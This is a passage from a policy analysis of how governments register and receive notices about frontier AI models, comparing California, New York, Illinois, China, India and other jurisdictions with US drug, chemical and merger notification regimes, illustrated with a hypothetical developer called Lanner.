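The dispute points to a weakness in SB 53. Because the law punishes companies for breaking their own promises, it encourages them to make vague ones. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini. OpenAI had committed itself to four categories and three tiers, so anyone could see that the tiers were missing. If it had promised only to "assess relevant risks using appropriate methods", the Midas Project would have had much less to complain about.

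Singer and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years. The argument for leaving developers some freedom is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can, which is why the American Enterprise Institute considers compulsory transparency the right starting point. But the state could require each framework to name the abilities that would worry the company, the test for each, the result that would count as alarming and what the company would do next, while leaving the answers to the company. Lanner could still choose a different test from its rivals'.

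California may go further. In November, an official report recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Most of these recommendations would presumably need legislation.

### Registration in New York

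New York finished its law later and gave officials more authority. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Under it, the new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, can write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large frontier developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

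Registration consists mainly of a disclosure statement. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file one before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. Registered developers also share the cost of administering the scheme. A company that doesn't file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. That comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

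New York's deadline for incident reports is much shorter than California's. If Lanner discovered a critical safety incident on 1 March, it would have to report it to New York by 4 March and to California by 16 March. Lanner would probably prepare one report for the earlier deadline and send it to both states, so New York's rule could speed up reporting elsewhere.

A short deadline helps less if a developer is slow to notice the incident. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and according to the California complaint, OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days afterwards. Even if the attack had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline running from discovery would have started only after the attack was over. Illinois starts the clock when the developer learns enough to form a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, according to McDermott's *Illinois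 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This prevents a company from waiting until an internal inquiry ends, but it can't make up for poor monitoring.

### Registering developers or models

A register of developers contains some facts that a notice about a model usually lacks, such as which legal entity is responsible and who owns it. The nonprofits' complaint names two OpenAI organisations and two SpaceX companies, and an official drafting a subpoena would also have to work out which entity to address. If a foreign state fund bought a third of Lanner, Plover's compute estimate would not show it.

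The register also lets officials notice missing filings. Once Lanner is on the list, DIGIT can expect a framework, regular summaries of internal risk and a report with every release. If nine months pass without a summary, an official can call the contact on file and ask why. With notices alone, officials can't distinguish a developer that has nothing to report from one that is ignoring the law.

A broader argument for focusing on companies comes from finance and insurance, where regulators often supervise firms rather than individual products because the products change too quickly. AI models change even faster, and a definition based on compute can become outdated while the companies at the frontier stay largely the same. New York's law only partly follows this reasoning, since a company must register only if it has a frontier model, which the law still defines by compute.

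Registration could give advance notice of a company's first frontier model. If a large retailer registered before training its first one in New York, DIGIT would learn of a new developer before the model existed. But DIGIT wouldn't get this notice for later models. Lanner's entry would look the same whether it had one frontier model or five, and it wouldn't change when Lanner started training the next one. The disclosure statement doesn't cover a model's size, abilities or release date.

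The register also leaves out frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, even though they have to report incidents. The first message DIGIT receives from such a company could therefore be an incident report.

New York could fix most of this by requiring registered developers to list their frontier models, including internal ones, and to update the list before each large training run. Each entry would need only a name, a compute estimate and a planned date. DIGIT's power to make rules may not extend that far, in which case the legislature would have to act. Smaller frontier developers could file the same entry without paying the fee.

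### Illinois and the problem of verification

Most of the information the states receive is self-reported by developers. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law also creates confidential channels for employees with safety concerns. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. Until then, employees may be the people most likely to reveal that a published report is wrong.

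Audits will have some of the same limitations as the frameworks. An auditor can easily check whether Lanner ran a named test before releasing Plover, but will struggle to judge whether it kept a promise to test "appropriately". The auditor may also depend on Lanner for its fee.

Singer and colleagues want California to get better at verification, and the state is starting by regulating the people who do it. According to the governor's announcement, one recently signed law creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another creates a state registry of AI auditors. California will register auditors and New York registers developers, but neither state registers models.

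New York has chosen to build some of this expertise at a university. Chip Dispatch reports that a new research centre at SUNY Binghamton, backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding, will evaluate advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. The centre could give the state technical advice without the cost of a large laboratory inside a financial regulator, but the law doesn't guarantee the centre access to unreleased models.

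### Sorting the reports

Singer and colleagues argue that California must also decide early how to sort incident reports. Both developers and members of the public can submit them, so a warning about stolen model weights might arrive alongside complaints that a chatbot was rude. California's office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

The forms don't make it easy for officials to decide which reports to read first. In New York, a report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California requires the same four items. Officials would also want to know whether the danger was continuing and whether other developers' models might have the same flaw, which two more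 questions on the form would cover.

The states could also compare the reports they receive. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that New York pass confidential reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. Officials would be more likely to notice a pattern, and a state without its own law could learn about a danger to its residents. More people could also leak a report, so New York might start by sharing only incidents that other states could act on.

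All of this needs staff. Governor Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), a little over three months before the law takes effect. New York's Attorney General announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). New York can draw on developers' fees, whereas SB 53 has no similar charge.

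California and Illinois send their reports to emergency agencies, which know how to respond quickly to disasters but have had little reason to learn how to evaluate AI models. The agencies will have to compete for people with that expertise. One contributor to Singer and colleagues' report has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI.

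## What do China's filing system and other countries' rules show?

China registers the AI services that companies offer to the public, rather than the companies themselves, as New York does. By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Although the process is formally a filing, for a public chatbot it works much like approval. Most countries without a leading developer have published a lot of advice and set up institutes to study models, but they require very little of the companies that make them.

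### Who has to file

China's system began with recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see in a news feed or video list. Under rules in force since March 2022, a company must file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The requirement depends on a service's reach, not on compute or capability. A company therefore has to file for a modest chatbot with a popular app, but may not have to file for a model that is excellent at hacking if it only uses that model internally.

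China originally required companies to file after launch. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an analysis by Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, quotes the rule, which gives a company ten working days from the start of the service to report its name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment, and the text it proposes to publish.

The published part of the filings was nearly useless. In one of the first 30, released in August 2022, the social network Weibo explained that its "hot search" list adds up searches, discussion and sharing, then multiplies the total by an interaction rate. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, remark that an outsider could essentially have guessed this. They also studied screenshots in the registry's user manual and found that officials received more information than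 the public did. Companies had to list each training dataset and its source, state whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment, but they didn't appear to have to hand over their code.

In January 2023 China extended filing to "deep synthesis", which means generating or altering text, sound, images or virtual characters. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) explains that both the company offering such a service and the company supplying the technology have to file. Baidu filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and website and once for its business products, so the number of filings isn't the same as the number of models.

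### How filing became approval

China's July 2023 rules on generative AI mostly repeat these duties, requiring a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 procedure. In practice, officials set up a second, much harder procedure alongside the first. Bit Wise reconstructed it from Chinese documents and from interviews conducted between April and June 2024 with several lawyers who had guided companies through it.

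A company usually completes the ordinary algorithm filing first, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. If its product is for the public, it then submits a longer security self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates test accounts so that the provincial office of the CAC can try the model before launch. If officials dislike the model's answers, the company adjusts it and the officials test it again, sometimes several times.

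The lawyers disagreed about who does the testing. Some said provincial offices ran their own tests, others said these offices only forwarded documents to the national office, and some said the CAC had outsourced the testing. If it has, the contractors are gaining much of the experience, the problem McKernon and colleagues warned about in their registry proposal.

Scholars disagree about whether to call the result registration or licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments with a local office and didn't need a licence. Matt Sheehan thought regulators had turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan on public chatbots, while Zhang's description fits the older algorithm filing better.

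China's filing procedure has no formal refusal. A company that doesn't pass changes its model and tries again, and the government publishes only the successes. A developer could therefore wait for a year without receiving a decision that it could challenge. Legislators elsewhere who want only notification should state in law that a company may launch as soon as it has filed, because officials can otherwise gradually turn an acknowledgement into a permit.

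The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers described a process that kept changing. One of them told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

### The latest count

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and its local offices now divide the work. A company with its own generative service files nationally, through its local office. A company whose app only calls a model that someone else has already filed registers with the local office. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) reports 1,245 national filings and 955 local registrations by the end of October 2026. Of these, 133 filings and 224 registrations were added in September and October. The new filings include three services that run on phones and one that imitates human companionship.

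China had 748 filings and 435 registrations at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). In ten months, filings had risen by two-thirds and registrations had more than doubled.

The autumn's 133 filings average about three per working day. America's testing centre, CAISI, has averaged about two evaluations a month. China splits the work among many provincial offices, but the gap is so large that most of its tests must be much shallower.

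Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number. A hospital in Shanghai can therefore find out which model a product uses before buying it. This is close to the customer check that McKernon and colleagues proposed, and the EU has nothing similar.

Outsiders have also used the public records to study the industry. Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* counted 971 registered tools that claimed to be "large models". State-linked organisations had registered about 22% of all generative tools, and foreign companies only 0.5%. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* used the records to argue that private companies drive Chinese AI development more than the state does, while local governments compete to attract them. The records are useful for learning who is in the market, but they wouldn't help anyone judge whether a particular model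 is dangerous.

Chinese officials use enforcement as well as filings. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly bulletin, reports that an enforcement campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products by July 2026. That is over six times the number of services filed and registered by October. Many of those products may have broken content rules rather than filing rules, but the figure suggests that a lot of AI activity happens outside the registry.

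### What Chinese officials learned

The CAC wasn't ready for the first filings. Sheehan and Du cite a report that ByteDance's staff had to explain their technology to CAC officials using "a mix of metaphors and simplified language". Sheehan and Du still thought that even a skeletal registry would be useful, because officials would learn from it what information they lacked and have a basis for demanding more. They compared it with China's early internet controls, which also looked clumsy until officials had slowly learned enough to tighten them.

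Later events fit that prediction fairly well. In 2022 officials collected documents after a service had launched. In 2024 they were trying out models themselves before launch, and a technical standard set out how companies should prepare. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the standard names more than 30 safety risks and that its drafters had added a security assessment of the model's underlying hardware and software since an October 2023 draft.

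It is harder to show that the filings caused these changes. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces the deep synthesis rules to public alarm about face-swap videos. Between 2017 and 2020, well before the registry existed, regulators tried stopgap measures and asked policy analysts and technical bodies to explore ways of regulating the technology. The registry did not reveal the need for rules on companion services either. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026) reports that the CAC and four other departments issued those rules in April 2026, which among other things bar providers from passing users' conversations to third parties. A companion service then appeared in the autumn's filings, in a new registry category that the rules had created.

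The evidence better supports the narrower claim that running a simple registry taught the CAC how to run a more demanding one. When generative AI arrived, the agency already had a form, a website and contacts at the big companies, and could add tests to them. It also learned its own limits. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce companies' costs. The separate route for apps built on models already filed now keeps hundreds of products out of the national queue.

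### Political content and small companies

One objection to treating China as a model is that its officials test mainly for political content. The 2023 rules require chatbots' output to reflect "core socialist values", and all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to agreed that the tests would focus on content.

The technical standard covers some risks that also worry regulators elsewhere, including bias, copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information. But even if a standard lists 30 risks, testers may spend most of their time on two or three. Officials who have become good at spotting forbidden answers about Chinese history haven't necessarily learned to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack. The CAC has clearly gained capacity, but much of it may be of little use to a government mainly worried about catastrophic misuse.

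The other common complaint is delay, which hurts small companies most because they have less cash to cover their expenses while they wait. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models and found that only about 45% had completed registration. But 60 of the models came from academic institutions that may never have planned to launch them. If none of those 60 had registered, about 56% of the rest had.

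Beijing's officials say they offer companies one-on-one guidance and have cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This is real counter-evidence, but the average covers only completed filings, so it leaves out companies that are still waiting. If nine companies finish in two months and a tenth is still waiting after a year, the average is still two months. Beijing is also unusually experienced. It had 325 completed filings by late October, as Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026) reports, or about a quarter of the national total.

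A start-up can avoid the national procedure by building on a model that another company has filed. This helps app makers but not small companies that want to train their own models, and it probably strengthens the large developers whose models others build on. Bit Wise suggests that some companies might focus on business customers or launch abroad first.

### India's two-week permission rule

On 1 March 2024, India's IT ministry issued an advisory asking platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering untested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. The advisory didn't explain how to tell whether a model was untested, how to apply, or how officials would decide. Start-ups protested, and a minister replied that only large platforms would need permission. On 15 March, the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies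 to label output that might be unreliable.

The CAC had run its algorithm registry for more than a year before the generative AI rules appeared. India started by requiring permission, the version of the duty that most depends on a registry, tests and trained reviewers, and it had none of these. If the ministry had asked only for each model's name, developer and release date, it would have needed just an inbox and a few people to read the submissions. It would also have known how many applications to expect if it later wanted to require permission.

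India has since taken a gentler approach. Schwab and colleagues found nine Indian documents with relevant provisions, only one of which is binding law. India's 2025 guidelines propose a national database of AI incidents and promise that reporting won't lead to penalties. Its computer emergency agency has also added AI-assisted hacking to the events that organisations should report within six hours. This addition may prove more useful than the database, because the agency's reporting channel already has a recipient and a deadline.

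### Twenty jurisdictions without a leading developer

India is one of the twenty jurisdictions in Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 study. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of provision: assessment of large-scale risks, testing of models, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and reports of serious incidents. They recorded a provision as absent only after completing a predefined search, and outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

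They found 382 provisions in 101 documents, but only 85 (22%) are in binding law. The EU and Brazil account for 44 of those 85, and ten jurisdictions have none. Britain has 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none puts a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model.

The study records only what documents require rather than what happens in practice, leaves out defence and national security, and takes its categories partly from EU law, which helps the EU score well. It also has no category for notices before release. The closest measure is whether someone who assesses a model's risks must send the results to a named authority. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions require this, so the government may never see the assessments that are done.

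Governments have assigned 46% of the risk assessment duties to public authorities. Of the 136 testing provisions, 23 set up institutes, toolkits or similar programmes without requiring any testing. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

| Approach to testing | Examples | Who tests | What can follow a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
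| Legal duty on the developer | EU | The developer; the AI Office may test too | Orders, fines or withdrawal |
| Testing by the state | Britain, Canada | A public institute, by agreement | Advice, which the developer may ignore |
| Published methods | Singapore, India | Anyone who chooses to | Nothing automatic |
| Existing powers over buyers and banks | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Government agencies and supervised companies | Action by a body that already oversees them |

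South Korea is hard to classify in the table. According to the study's summary, no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models, but the detailed findings list such a requirement in South Korea's AI law, so the summary is evidently too broad. The Korean requirement covers few models because it applies only to those that exceed 10^26 FLOP, are state-of-the-art and meet a severity test. Dunlin, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be covered in South Korea. The Korean law also has no channel for reporting serious incidents, although the government was consulting on a further rule that might add one.

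These countries can be more active than their lack of binding law suggests. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Japan's government also makes its suppliers of generative AI complete check sheets, and it checks a system again after a major model update. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. An institute without powers can still help in such a country by passing its findings to a buyer or supervisor that can act on them. But relying on goodwill has limits, as in Canada, where the main frontier developers never signed the voluntary code.

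### What an importing country could gain

A country that only imports models can't inspect a developer's offices, and its market may be too small to give it bargaining power. But its hospitals and banks will still depend on foreign models, and officials would learn from a notice which models are coming and whom to call when something goes wrong.

The easiest way for a country to get a notice is to ask for a copy of one filed elsewhere. Suppose Lanner already sells Plover in a country that has no developers of its own but requires companies like Lanner to send it every notice they file elsewhere. In January, its officials would receive the EU notice about Dunlin. They could ask which local customers were likely to get the model, whether Lanner had tested its safeguards in the local language, and whether it planned to publish the weights. They wouldn't have to calculate training compute, because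 the EU's rule would already have identified the model.

This would cost Lanner almost nothing. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that developers can easily vary their paperwork by country, giving European customers full documents and everyone else far fewer for the same model. An importing country therefore can't rely on EU law to get these documents. But the expensive documents will already exist, so the country only needs a legal basis for requesting them.

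Governments could learn more by exchanging information directly, including early warning about developers that don't yet do business in their country. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to use compatible entries so that governments can share information quickly in an emergency. But developers submit notices in confidence, so the first recipient would need their consent or a legal power to share them. Governments could start by sharing less sensitive facts, such as a model's name, its developer's contact details and any safety warning.

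Schwab and colleagues suggest that, in return, importing countries keep their own records of serious incidents, using the harm categories in the EU's code of practice, and share them with the AI Office. If three hospitals in Nairobi reported the same dangerous fault in Dunlin, Kenya might have no way to make Lanner fix it. The AI Office could, and it would learn of a fault that European hospitals hadn't yet noticed.

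The weaker partner in such an arrangement would have to accept the stronger one's priorities and methods. It could also lose access for reasons unrelated to it, as Britain's testers did in September. It should therefore have at least one source of information of its own, and government purchasing is probably the easiest. For example, a health ministry can refuse to buy a product unless the seller names the underlying model, supplies the notices filed elsewhere and promises to report serious faults. This works even if the country has no AI law.

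None of these arrangements would reliably cover a model like Sanderling, whose foreign developer uploads the weights and notifies nobody. An importing country would have to learn of the model from public download sites or from another government that had tested it. If the developer also ran a public chatbot in China, officials could look for the chatbot in the CAC's published list, but they would learn only that it had passed a review that mostly concerned the content of its answers.

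## What have notification duties in other industries taught their regulators?

China has run its registry for less than five years and the EU has collected AI notices for sixteen months, so neither can show what a regulator learns over decades. American regulators of drugs, chemicals and mergers have received notices for decades. In each of these fields, a company must wait for a set period after notifying, which the EU doesn't require of AI developers. The American regulators learned very different amounts, mainly because their rules differed on what evidence companies had to submit and who had to prove what.

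### Drugs: one notice, then approval

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an Investigational New Drug application. The application contains the results of animal tests, details of how the company makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The company may start 30 days after the FDA receives it, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". Because the company doesn't need explicit approval, this step works much like notification with a waiting period. But the FDA can also halt the trial later, and the company must submit far more evidence than an AI developer sends the EU.

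The later steps form an approval process. The company tests the drug for toxicity, usually in healthy volunteers, and then for safety and effectiveness in patients. It can't sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved the drug. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, call this combination of compulsory tests and a veto "approval regulation", and argue that each part strengthens the other. Officials can insist on a well-designed trial because the company needs the results to reach the market. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so they will soon need the agency's approval again and have good reason not to mislead it.

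Requiring drug companies to submit evidence made the FDA, and many people outside it, much more expert. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), which draws on a workshop of former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists, describes the early drug industry as about as opaque as AI is today. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until companies had to produce evidence to enter the market. The FDA also analyzes company data itself, and sometimes reaches a different conclusion. Doctors can then refuse to prescribe a drug they think doesn't help, and insurers can refuse to pay for it.

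This experience changed the tests. As Carpenter and Ezell explain, the FDA now approves many drugs on the basis of "surrogate endpoints", early signs such as a shrinking tumour that stand in for the outcomes people care about, such as living longer. Officials can judge whether a sign is reliable only after seeing many trials that measured both the sign and the outcome.

This system took most of a century to build, and disasters prompted much of it. A 1906 law let officials act against drugs only once they were on sale. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, Congress required companies to submit proof of safety before selling a drug. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in other countries, Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

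The FDA learns much less once companies no longer need its agreement. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. The drug case is therefore good evidence that compulsory testing builds expertise, but weak evidence that the 30-day notice would have done so without the later veto.

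The FDA also has a large budget, $7.2 billion in 2024, although that covers food and medical devices as well as drugs. Drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews since 1992. The AI Now Institute warns that the agency has to present its budgets regularly to these companies, which gives them some leverage over it.

### Chemicals: a notice without tests

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it starts making a new chemical. The notice covers the chemical's identity, how the company will make it, the expected volume and uses, and how people might be exposed to it. The company must include any test results it has, but the 1976 law didn't generally require it to run tests.

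*Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, includes the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of how much test data companies submitted in their notices about new chemicals. Most notices contained no test data of any kind, and only about 15% had data on health or safety. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so companies had little reason to do them voluntarily.

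EPA scientists predicted a chemical's dangers by comparing it with similar, already tested molecules. They used these predictions, along with the chemical's expected uses and exposure, to select about 20% of the notices for a full review. The agency believed its prediction models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger.

The EPA had few ways to check how accurate its models' predictions were. In 1993, the EPA and the EU compared the predictions with test results from notices that companies had filed with European regulators. The models were good at identifying chemicals that break down slowly but worse at identifying those that break down easily. A 2001 study by the manufacturer PPG Industries found that the models predicted the effects of certain polymers on rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about the effects on algae growth in about a quarter of cases. Officials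 who don't receive test results can become experienced at making predictions and still not know how often they are right.

### Who had to prove what

The EPA could order a company to test a chemical, but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was likely to be substantial. It also had to show that existing data were inadequate. It was hard to show these things without the tests the EPA was trying to get. *Chemical Regulation* (Stephenson, 2006), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, reports that a testing rule took between two and ten years to finish. The EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews in 1979. Since 1976 it had banned or restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals.

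The EPA did far better with new chemicals, even though the notices contained little information. By 2006 it had reviewed about 40,000 of them, and those reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600, or roughly 9%. Some of those actions were probably minor, but the contrast with five is still striking.

The burden of proof explains much of the difference between how the EPA regulated new and existing chemicals. The EPA could restrict a new chemical if information was lacking and it found that the chemical *may* present an unreasonable risk. To restrict an existing one, it had to show that the chemical presents or will present such a risk, choose the least burdensome remedy, and defend the decision in court with substantial evidence. A company that hasn't started production also has less to lose by accepting conditions than one with a working factory.

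Confidentiality claims limited what anyone outside the EPA could learn from the notices. About 95% of notices contained information that the company had marked as confidential, and the EPA lacked the staff to challenge many of these claims. It generally couldn't share confidential material with state or foreign governments, even though state officials wanted some of it to plan for chemical accidents. GAO noted that Canadian law allowed sharing with foreign governments that agreed to protect the information. American industry representatives said they wouldn't object to a similar rule with strong safeguards.

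### The 2016 reform

Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016. The EPA must now make a formal decision about the risk of each new chemical before a company can manufacture it, so the notification became a form of approval. The EPA can also order tests without first writing a rule and charge companies larger fees.

GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that the EPA typically decided on new chemicals within the 90-day review period less than 10% of the time. GAO's *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023) found that the agency had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals since 2016, partly because of gaps in workforce planning.

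The old law let a company start production on day 91 if officials hadn't reviewed its notice by then, but the new law makes the company wait. The reform therefore shifted much of the burden of understaffing from the public to the companies. A legislator would most want to know whether the longer reviews caught more dangerous chemicals, and the missed deadlines don't show that.

### Mergers: time to go to court

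The Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act of 1976 requires companies planning a large merger to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, then wait, typically for 30 days. If officials see a possible threat to competition, they can issue a "second request" for far more documents and data. The companies can't complete the deal until they have complied and waited again, usually for another 30 days. Officials never approve a merger, and they have to persuade a court if they want to block one.

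Before the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, officials often learned about a merger after it had happened, and separating companies that have combined their staff and factories is slow and expensive. William Baer, then head of the FTC's competition bureau, said in a speech that advance notice had "dramatically changed" how the agencies enforce merger law (Baer (1996)). The FTC's *FY2020 HSR Annual Report* (2021) explains that the Act works together with the agencies' power to seek a preliminary court order. The notice gives officials time, and the order lets them prevent harm while the case continues.

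The plan by Cintas, a uniform company, to buy its rival UniFirst for $5.5 billion shows the whole process. Both companies certified that they had complied with their second requests. Two months later, on 2 December 2026, the FTC and several states sued to block the purchase (Robinson, 2026, *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*). Cintas will fight the case, saying the deal is lawful.

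Few notified deals receive a second request. The FTC's *FY 2025 HSR Annual Report* counts 2,006 notified deals, and Epstein Becker Green's *Annual HSR Report Stable Merger Filings Rising Share of Billion Dollar Deals* counts 41 second requests that year, or about 2%. Merger law also covers deals too small to require notification, but the vast majority of enforcement cases involve notified ones. This suggests that officials depend heavily on the notices, although notified deals are also larger and probably more likely to harm competition.

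Officials became more skilled as well as better informed. Coate (2009) recalls in *Bush, Clinton, Bush* that during the 1980s both agencies gained experience in evaluating detailed data before deciding how a merger would affect competition. By the end of that decade, they had largely settled on a method of analysis. But the notices created work that officials couldn't postpone. In a speech during a later merger boom, an FTC official said that filings had nearly doubled in three years and that the agency had moved staff from other investigations to handle them.

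### The fight over a longer form

The agencies have recently had trouble getting more information at the first stage. In February 2025 they introduced a longer notification form because they considered the existing one, which was nearly 50 years old, insufficient for modern deals. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later. According to Mondaq's *Denying FTC Request Fifth Circuit Ends Stay Putting Old HSR Form Back* (2026), the court held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and hadn't shown that the benefits reasonably outweighed the costs, which the FTC estimated at three times those of the old form.

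The court also found that the FTC couldn't connect the old form's faults to any failure to detect illegal mergers. Mondaq's *Merger Filing Update Expanded HSR Form Requirements Remain in Effect* recounts the court's observation that the FTC investigates only 8% of notified deals, so the other 92% of companies would pay more for nothing. That argument is incomplete, because officials can't know which deals to investigate until they have read the notices, but it is a reasonable objection to asking every company for details that matter only in a few cases.

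The agencies are using the old form again, though companies may choose the longer one. In March they asked the public how well the longer form had worked (FTC (2026)). On 26 May an appeals court paused the case until the end of the year while the agencies considered a new rule, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update Status Quo While Agencies Consider New Premerger Rules* (2026). The agencies hoped to propose one by then, but don't appear to have done so by early December.

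An AI authority could avoid this problem by recording from the start what its form fails to reveal. If officials discover a dangerous ability that a developer knew about but didn't have to report, they should write down which question would have revealed it. When they later want a longer form, they will have the evidence that the FTC lacked. The legislature could also state clearly that the authority may revise its questions.

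### What made the notices useful

| | Drug trials | New chemicals, 1976–2016 | New chemicals since 2016 | Mergers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required evidence | Animal tests, manufacturing details and a trial plan | Expected uses and volume, plus any existing tests | The same, plus any tests the EPA orders | Facts about the deal and the businesses; much more on request |
| Waiting time | 30 days | 90 days | 90 days in law, usually longer in practice | Typically 30 days; longer after a second request |
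| If officials do nothing | The trial can start | Production can start | Production can't start | The deal can close |
| Staff | Large specialist agency | Scientists who relied on predictions | Workforce gaps and missed deadlines | Two agencies, stretched when filings surge |
| Fees | Companies help pay for later drug reviews | Small | Larger | Companies pay to file |
| Power to intervene | Can halt the trial | Can restrict a chemical that may be risky | Must decide on every chemical | Can ask a court to block the deal |

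The length of the wait explains little of the difference between merger and chemical review. Chemical officials had three times as long as merger officials for a first look, but usually had no test results to examine. Merger officials can manage with a fairly short form because they can demand the company's internal documents if something worries them, and the company can't close the deal until it hands them over. The EPA had to write a rule to get equivalent information, and by then the chemical might have been on sale for years.

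Officials also need to find out whether their judgements were right. Drug regulators see the results of the trials they allowed, but the EPA often never learned whether a chemical it had let through was harmful. An AI authority that read a developer's predictions but never compared them with tests or incidents would have much the same problem as the EPA.

Regulators that coped with large numbers of notices examined most of them only briefly. Before 2016, the EPA gave about one in five a full review, and merger officials issue a second request for information on about one in fifty. When Congress required a formal decision on every chemical submitted, the EPA could no longer save time by letting apparently harmless ones through without a decision.

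### How well the lessons transfer to AI

AI developers change their products much faster than chemical companies do. A new solvent may stay on the market for decades, so a delay of several months is tolerable. If Lanner, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, upgraded its model Dunlin every three months and each upgrade started a 90-day wait, Lanner would always be waiting. A 30-day wait that overlapped with Lanner's final tests would delay releases much less, especially if only major changes required a new wait. But officials would have to meet the deadline. If they took a year, as an understaffed agency might, Dunlin could be obsolete before it was released.

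There are also far fewer AI developers than companies planning mergers. At the twenty large models a year assumed earlier, a regulator that looked closely at only 2% would examine one every two and a half years and learn almost nothing. It could and should examine most of them. But officials would see too few cases to learn from statistics as drug regulators can, and each developer has more bargaining power than one drug company among hundreds.

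The EPA's experience with new chemicals is most relevant to uses of a model that nobody knows about at release. Companies had to estimate a chemical's uses and volume but generally didn't have to correct the estimate if it proved wrong. The EPA could write a rule requiring a new notice for a significant new use, but GAO found that the agency did so for only a small percentage of new chemicals. The uses of a general-purpose model are even harder to predict. A developer might describe its model as a programming tool and discover six months later that hospitals were using it for diagnosis. A duty to report major changes should therefore cover important new uses too, so that officials don't have to write a separate rule for each model.

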